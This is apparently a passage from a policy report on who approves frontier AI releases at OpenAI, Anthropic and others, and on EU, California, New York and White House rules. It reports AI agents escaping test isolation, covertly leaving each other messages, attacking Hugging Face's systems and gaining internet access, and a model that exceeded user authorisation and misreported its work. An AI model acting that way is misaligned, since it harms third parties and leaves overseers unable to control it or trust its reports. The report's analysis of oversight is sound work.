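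The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A delay could be anything from three more days of testing to a refusal to release the company's main product. The absence of pushback may mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked them to give up much. Outsiders could judge the objections to NASA's 2006 shuttle launch because they became public within days, but no similar information is available about OpenAI's two delays.

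### Safety staff under the head of research

The committee depends on what OpenAI's safety staff find and pass on, and in July 2026 the company changed whom those staff report to. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, drawing on a staff memo seen by WIRED, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese in her new role as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

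Chen's argument is a good one, and it resembles Admiral Bowman's for leaving safety to line managers at Naval Reactors. But the engineers there kept a veto, and OpenAI's safety teams have no published equivalent. An executive responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between them, and those conflicts may then never reach the advisory group or the board. In the terms of the three lines model, OpenAI moved part of its second line into the first.

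The Financial Times went further and reported that, in the same month, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The dispute shows that outsiders can learn little from an organisation chart, since a company can keep a team's name while dividing its work among other groups.

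### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The incident is relevant to this report because of what people at OpenAI knew beforehand and who had the authority to stop the tests.

Not For Private Gain drew up a chronology from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving messages for each other, but did not understand how significant this was. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI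 took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

Staff had at least three chances to escalate the problem, but each time they seem to have treated it as a technical fault to repair. Like the reviewers at Davis-Besse, they had the evidence but did not see what it meant. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because someone had to decide to do it. That person's name and rank do not appear to be public. If OpenAI had required a signature to restart a test after a containment failure, someone would have had to ask what caused the crash.

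By September it was still not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures or played any part in the decisions. Its remit covers model development as well as deployment, so the tests were within its authority. But a committee that meets part-time to review releases has no routine way to learn that a test has gone wrong. A requirement to report every escape from a test environment to the committee, and to get its approval before resuming, would have brought the matter to the directors by 4 July at the latest.

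OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. This is reasonable, since no other body in the organisation is as independent of management. But the investigation should cover whether the committee itself had been paying enough attention, and the committee's members are as badly placed to judge this as the review board member who helped to investigate Davis-Besse.

### Pauses in training and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

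On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. The pause was the first time the company had halted any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

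The framework required OpenAI to halt at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, before publishing a new version. The company listed safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring, but unlike a medicines regulator, it chose them when a product was already waiting.

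Under one of the new safeguards, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, before this safeguard was introduced, staff had let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

A second pause soon followed. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures.

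On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Jain said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had not found the right balance between persistence and restraint. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

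The public statements do not name the person who made the decision. Under the framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen, after a recommendation from the advisory group. The committee could have insisted on it, but OpenAI did not credit the committee with this decision or with either pause, so they do not count as further uses of its power. The decision and the pauses show that OpenAI's management will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, at least in the months after a public failure and with an attorney general investigating. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also made some commercial sense, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

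### Safety cases and reviews before each stage

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to earlier in a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and says the stricter requirements slow its releases.

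The review before internal deployment fills one of the largest gaps in a rule that covers only public releases. Staff can give an internal model access to code, messages and company systems, so a badly behaved model can do damage without any customer using it. But the first review comes when a model leaves the research stage, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. During the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models keep trying to break out of isolation.

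OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves the two bodies' role vague, because the company can decide which cases they see. A firm rule would specify which models must go to the committee and what happens to a model while its review is pending.

The safety cases are also at an early stage. In September OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI could repeat the failure of the Nimrod's safety case if its research staff write the case, the advisory group reads a summary and the committee sees only the recommendation.

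### California's lawsuit

In May, before the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the 2025 agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

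Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about both. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state is asking a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

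OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the detailed reports it had published, some of them independent. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not answer the more specific allegations that OpenAI missed warnings and broke its own policies. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

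The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the directors who are supposed to restrain the business belong to an organisation that may have to pay if they fail. But the two claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance, not a breach of the 2025 agreement, so the court may never decide whether the committee did its job. The case also shows a limit of that agreement, in which OpenAI promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. A year later, Bonta complained that the company had answered his subpoenas mainly with public material, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

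### Staff, overlapping boards and secrecy

Not For Private Gain's strongest criticism is about staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and by September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. Most of the people it had announced worked on grants. OpenAI must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore probably get help by asking, but until it does, its members have to rely on information from the people they oversee, as Boeing's directors did before the 737 MAX crashes. A safety officer who worked for the committee, and could be dismissed only by it, would fix much of this problem.

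The overlap between the boards is a more complicated problem. In September the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Critics counted six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who joined in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards must pursue profit in some decisions and ignore it in others, sometimes about the same model on the same day. OpenAI gives them annual training on this, which seems a weak remedy. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who already know the company's launch plans are harder to surprise. The 2025 agreement required OpenAI to appoint a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named one by early September. Even after that appointment, most of the Foundation's directors would also sit on the company's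 board.

Secrecy makes both problems harder to judge. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some details private, since explaining why a model failed a weapons test could help someone misuse it. Those reasons do not apply to the contract that defines the committee's approval right, or to the number of releases the committee has delayed since Kolter testified. Critics asked OpenAI to include this information in its first annual report on its mission, which was due around the end of October 2026.

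Not For Private Gain itself rated OpenAI as compliant with its promise that the committee could halt releases, and only "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first. Both ratings seem about right. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow down a release when management is willing to listen. Nobody has yet seen it stop a release that management was determined to make, and it had no visible influence on the tests that did the most harm. Its legal powers were already broad enough to cover those tests, but it appears to have lacked someone whose job was to tell it that they had gone wrong.

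## Safety officers and release decisions at Anthropic and other AI companies

OpenAI gives its strongest safety power to a committee of part-time directors. Anthropic relies more on a named safety officer, who shares the final decision with the chief executive. Few other AI companies have published this much about who approves a release.

### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them.

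Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 54 per cent. The gap between best practice and the typical company was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20. Companies also have the least excuse for low scores in governance, since they could copy most governance practices from older industries without waiting for better ways of testing AI.

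The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic, with 75 per cent, described such a role in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25 per cent each for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The researchers also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

According to the study, a published framework may not match what a company does, and the scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could have an influential safety officer without mentioning the role in its framework, or describe the role well but ignore the person who holds it. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework since the study, so its score of 34 per cent does not apply to the current text.

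### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, puts a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and decides what the policy means where it is unclear.

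Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Staff experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it.

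The policy does not make clear whether the officer can refuse a release. If the chief executive and the officer must both approve, each has a veto, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement and no rule that a model stays unreleased until both agree. It also has no equivalent of a formal risk acceptance, so if the chief executive released a model against the officer's advice, nobody would have to sign a statement of the residual risk or tell the directors that the officer had objected. The directors do receive the colleagues' criticisms along with the report, which is more than NASA's senior officials received before the Challenger launch.

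Anthropic also does not issue a Risk Report with every release, whereas a Qualified Person signs for every batch of medicine. When Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the procedure for joint approval and for informing the board applies only to the reports. The officer's general duty to approve deployments still applies to these releases, but it is described in much less detail.

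An officer at Anthropic would also have little in the policy to cite in the earlier example, where a company wants to launch before its network-attack test is finished. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. The officer could still object, but mainly on personal judgement.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the safety officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that a year later he was also guiding the company's long-term research and overseeing foundation model development. An officer in that position helps run the work that creates the risk. Kaplan also held about 242 million Anthropic shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so he fails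 Rosenbacke and colleagues' test that the challenger should not gain if the decision goes through.

A co-founder has some advantages in the role. Kaplan understands the models, and a chief executive would find it much harder to intimidate or dismiss him than a hired compliance officer. But that protection comes from his standing, and the policy does not protect a successor who lacks it.

### What a signature meant before and after February 2026

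Anthropic's previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set required safeguards for each capability threshold. The chief executive and the officer had a narrower decision to make under it. They decided whether a model was safely below the threshold and, if not, whether the safeguards were good enough. If staff could not show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as having crossed that threshold. If Anthropic could not meet the required safeguards even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

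Approval therefore meant that the model met a standard set in advance, as a Qualified Person's certificate does, but Anthropic had written the standard itself. A footnote weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

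A complete rewrite in February 2026 dropped the general commitment to hold back. Each Risk Report must now explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer are therefore approving that judgement, which is closer to accepting a risk than to certifying a product. They can honestly approve a model whose risks they consider high. An officer who wants to refuse can no longer cite a decisive rule and has to win an argument about risks and benefits, in which the chief executive can always cite pressure from competitors.

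Anthropic still makes some firm commitments. It promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promises to delay a model that could dramatically accelerate research if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither condition is met when a competitor with weak safety measures is close behind, which is when the pressure to launch would be greatest.

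Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the second reason as a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the people responsible for declaring it had a reason not to.

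These declarations had already become difficult by 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The company admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on that assessment alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. The rewrite then replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Critics could say that Anthropic raised the limit as its models approached it, and Anthropic could reply that it could no longer reliably tell whether a model had crossed the old one. The company's motives would have mattered less if an outside body had approved the change.

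Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it would break, and they value the Risk Reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may drop their own promises without publishing any such reports. They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since drafted its own bill.

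One of their suggestions was to require the board's sign-off before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain capability level, which they considered a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Anthropic updated the policy four times between February and July without adopting this suggestion.

### The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

Anthropic's board now hears about decisions later than it used to. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to give the board a decision to deploy, and the evidence, before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they share their decisions promptly after approving a Risk Report. The collective action argument does not explain this change, because telling the board a few days before a launch would hardly put Anthropic behind its competitors.

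The same information goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic intends it to have five members, with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It could replace directors who ignored warnings, but probably not in time to affect a launch a week away. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

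In one situation, the chief executive and the officer need both the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report. This applies when they conclude that a model is dangerous but that releasing it would add little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous, and that comparison plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is the strongest check in the policy, and it covers an argument that any company in a race will find tempting. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can avoid the vote by justifying the release by the model's benefits instead, much as US agencies have avoided waivers by relabelling their AI systems.

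OpenAI's committee has broader power on paper, but Anthropic's trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, own nothing that gains value from a launch.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale disclosed that the board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The July policy assigns every task to the full board and does not mention the committee, so the committee's role in releases is unclear. An officer with a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might reasonably prefer to take it to the committee, because the full board's chair is his sister Daniela Amodei, who is also Anthropic's president.

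Anthropic's seven co-founders, including both Amodeis and Kaplan, will keep control of most shareholder votes through a company they own together. It holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how the share is voted. Outside investors therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic release models faster, which removes one source of pressure on a safety officer, though the founders' wealth still depends on the company's success. Anthropic's directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, while OpenAI's must leave shareholders' interests out of safety decisions.

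### METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has examined how well Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the evidence behind it. Part of the report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the company's policy, it crosses its threshold for automated research if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

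The public version of the report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

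METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's and METR's estimates differ very little, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and crossing it has consequences.

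The policy requires a full external review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The people who approve the report therefore also largely decide whether an outsider has to check it. In this case Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in its amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. That should make outside review compulsory for future reports with significant redactions.

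METR's review was thorough, drawing on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, but METR published its findings roughly three months after the report. Readers also have to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks.

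That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but it does not explain why the public report sounded more certain than the private one. The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees were entitled to the private version and could have compared the two, but the policy makes nobody responsible for doing so. A safety officer who approves a risk assessment should also have to confirm that the public summary conveys the same degree of doubt.

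The terms of such reviews also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter review of the same report's section on misaligned AI, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. By November, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Without that right, readers could not have known how much evidence was missing.

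### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the release can go ahead. The framework does not specify which body, though an earlier version gave several internal councils as examples, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. A council of senior employees is not independent of management, and outsiders cannot tell which members would be accountable for a bad release.

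Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, leaves the final release decision to executive officers or their delegates. The officers run the company's AI governance programme, which gives them some distance from the product teams. Staff must send them a recommendation arguing that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is close to a formal risk acceptance, except that the person accepting the risk could be a fairly junior delegate.

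Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team decided whether to release a model. After staff assessed the residual risk, the team could ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta also committed not to release a model it rated as high risk until it had reduced that risk, and to stop developing one it rated as critical. These limits are useful, but the same leaders could influence the rating, and leaving the decision to an unnamed team makes no individual responsible.

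xAI took a different approach in August 2025 by publishing a numerical limit. It would accept the risk of deploying a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. It also planned to assign an owner to each major risk, but its framework did not make clear who would approve a release. A numerical limit is easy for an outsider to check and hard for an executive to reinterpret before a launch. But a safety officer who could refuse only models that broke this one would have had to approve a model that lied 40 per cent of the time.

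## What AI laws and government agreements require of boards and officers

No AI law in force requires a company to get a safety officer's approval before it releases a model. The EU comes closest. Its code of practice expects large developers to have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. California and New York require developers to publish how they make release decisions but let them choose who decides. A voluntary agreement with the White House also calls for a board committee. Under all of these, a chief executive could overrule the safety officer without signing a formal acceptance of the risk.

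### The four responsibilities in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act does not specify who in the company must do this. More detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which companies may choose to sign. Measure 8.1 of its safety chapter divides the work into four responsibilities:

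- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and can assign parts of it to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, who helps and checks the owners and carries out risk assessments.
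- **Assurance** goes to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The executive who holds the third responsibility, monitoring, must not also be responsible for the core business that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. Jared Kaplan was overseeing model development at Anthropic in 2025 while serving as its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's safety teams now report to a vice president of research and safety. Neither executive would meet this requirement, although either company may have given the monitoring role to someone else.

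Companies have some flexibility with this condition. A company that follows all four parts is presumed to satisfy Measure 8.1, but another may divide the responsibilities differently if it can argue that this suits its structure. Small and medium-sized companies need an executive who monitors risk, but that executive may also run research.

The Code also does not give the monitoring executive the right to sign off on deployment decisions, protection against dismissal or direct access to the board. But it does require the company to give people in all four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. It lists independence for risk staff and freedom from retaliation only as examples of a healthy risk culture.

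### Release decisions under the Code

Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the Code may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as holding the model back or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. The rule covers internal deployment as well as public release. It has no override procedure, so in principle nobody at the company can accept a risk above the limit.

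But the company sets the limit itself, though it must justify its criteria and include a safety margin. An executive who wants to launch will usually argue that the risk is within the limit. If the monitoring executive disagrees, the Code does not specify whose judgement prevails.

The Code would make it hard for the company in the earlier example to defend launching before its network-attack test is finished. Cyberattack capability is one of the risks that every signatory must assess before release, using tests that are at least state of the art. The company could still argue that related tests and a wide safety margin were enough, but it would have to do so in its Model Report to the EU's AI Office. That report explains why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to go ahead, but it need not mention that the safety officer objected.

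The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more working days if it has received an interim report with the company's justification and believes the company is acting in good faith. Under Britain's Condition 13 for nuclear sites, by contrast, the regulator should often learn of a disagreement before the work starts.

The Code does require some records that could reveal an override. At least once a year, a signatory must review whether it has followed its own safety framework and record each failure to do so, with the reasons. It must also track its key decisions about systemic risk and give that information to the AI Office on request. These records cover departures from the framework, though, so if a safety officer objected to a release that the framework allows, the company would not clearly have to record the objection.

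### Enforcement since August 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 8.1, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

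The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

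The Commission could not fine a company just for breaking Measure 8.1, because a fine must be based on the Act itself, which does not require a safety executive or a board committee. But a badly designed safety role would be evidence that the company was not managing its risks properly. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced any fine under these powers, so nobody yet knows how much weight it will give to a company's internal structure.

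How closely the AI Office can check compliance will depend heavily on staffing. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies and wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A unit that size could interview the monitoring executives and read the minutes of disputed decisions, while a much smaller one would probably have to rely on organisation charts.

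### California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework.

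California's SB 53 does not require a safety officer, a board committee or a sign-off. A company could probably comply by stating in its framework that the chief executive decides after reading a summary of the test results. But if the company voluntarily promises in that framework not to release a model without the safety officer's approval, releasing one without that approval breaks the law.

It also gives companies a reason not to promise one, or to put the promise in a separate document, as OpenAI did with some of its stricter commitments. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, or about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

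SB 53's whistleblower rules do more to connect safety staff with directors. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which would normally include a safety officer. The company may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses. Directors should therefore hear of a warning within about three months, which may be well after the launch it concerned.

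An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required more of individual executives. Developers would have had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and send the attorney general an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to describe what the signer reviewed and how they checked that the company complied. This requirement resembles the standard British regulators applied to TSB's chief information officer.

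SB 1047 would have allowed a company to submit its first signed statement up to 30 days after releasing a model, so the signature would not have been a sign-off on the release. The signer would have been more like Boeing's accountable executive than an independent challenger, because a chief technology officer often runs the work that creates the risk. A separate clause would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the company would have been the first to judge that risk.

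Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The veto is therefore little evidence that a signed statement would have been unworkable.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was stricter than California's SB 53, but the state later weakened it. The original version required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance and prohibited them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in early 2026. The final version largely follows SB 53, requiring developers to publish a framework and adopt internal governance practices of their own choosing. It drops the ban on deployment and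 does not require a safety officer or board committee.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

That department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to have a chief information security officer, who must report to the board in writing at least once a year. Each year, this officer and the firm's highest-ranking executive must also sign either a statement that the firm has complied or an acknowledgment of where it has not. The department therefore has experience supervising such roles, but it is unclear whether the RAISE Act would let it require AI developers to have them.

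### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, using the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
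2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The fourth layer would give directors several sources of information besides the chief executive, which Boeing's board lacked before the 737 MAX crashes. The outside audit also goes further than Measure 8.1, which asks for external assurance only where appropriate. But the second layer requires a team rather than a named officer, and the accord doesn't require anyone to approve a release. A committee responsible for getting problems fixed might hold a model back until they are fixed, or it might accept a promise to fix them after launch.

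The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard points out, and the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from a system of accreditation. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the commitments take up a single page, which leaves little room to define an independent director. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so even a committee of outsiders there would depend on his goodwill.

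The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies did not promise to report overrides, although federal agencies must report their AI waivers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, which includes a power to halt a release, goes much further.

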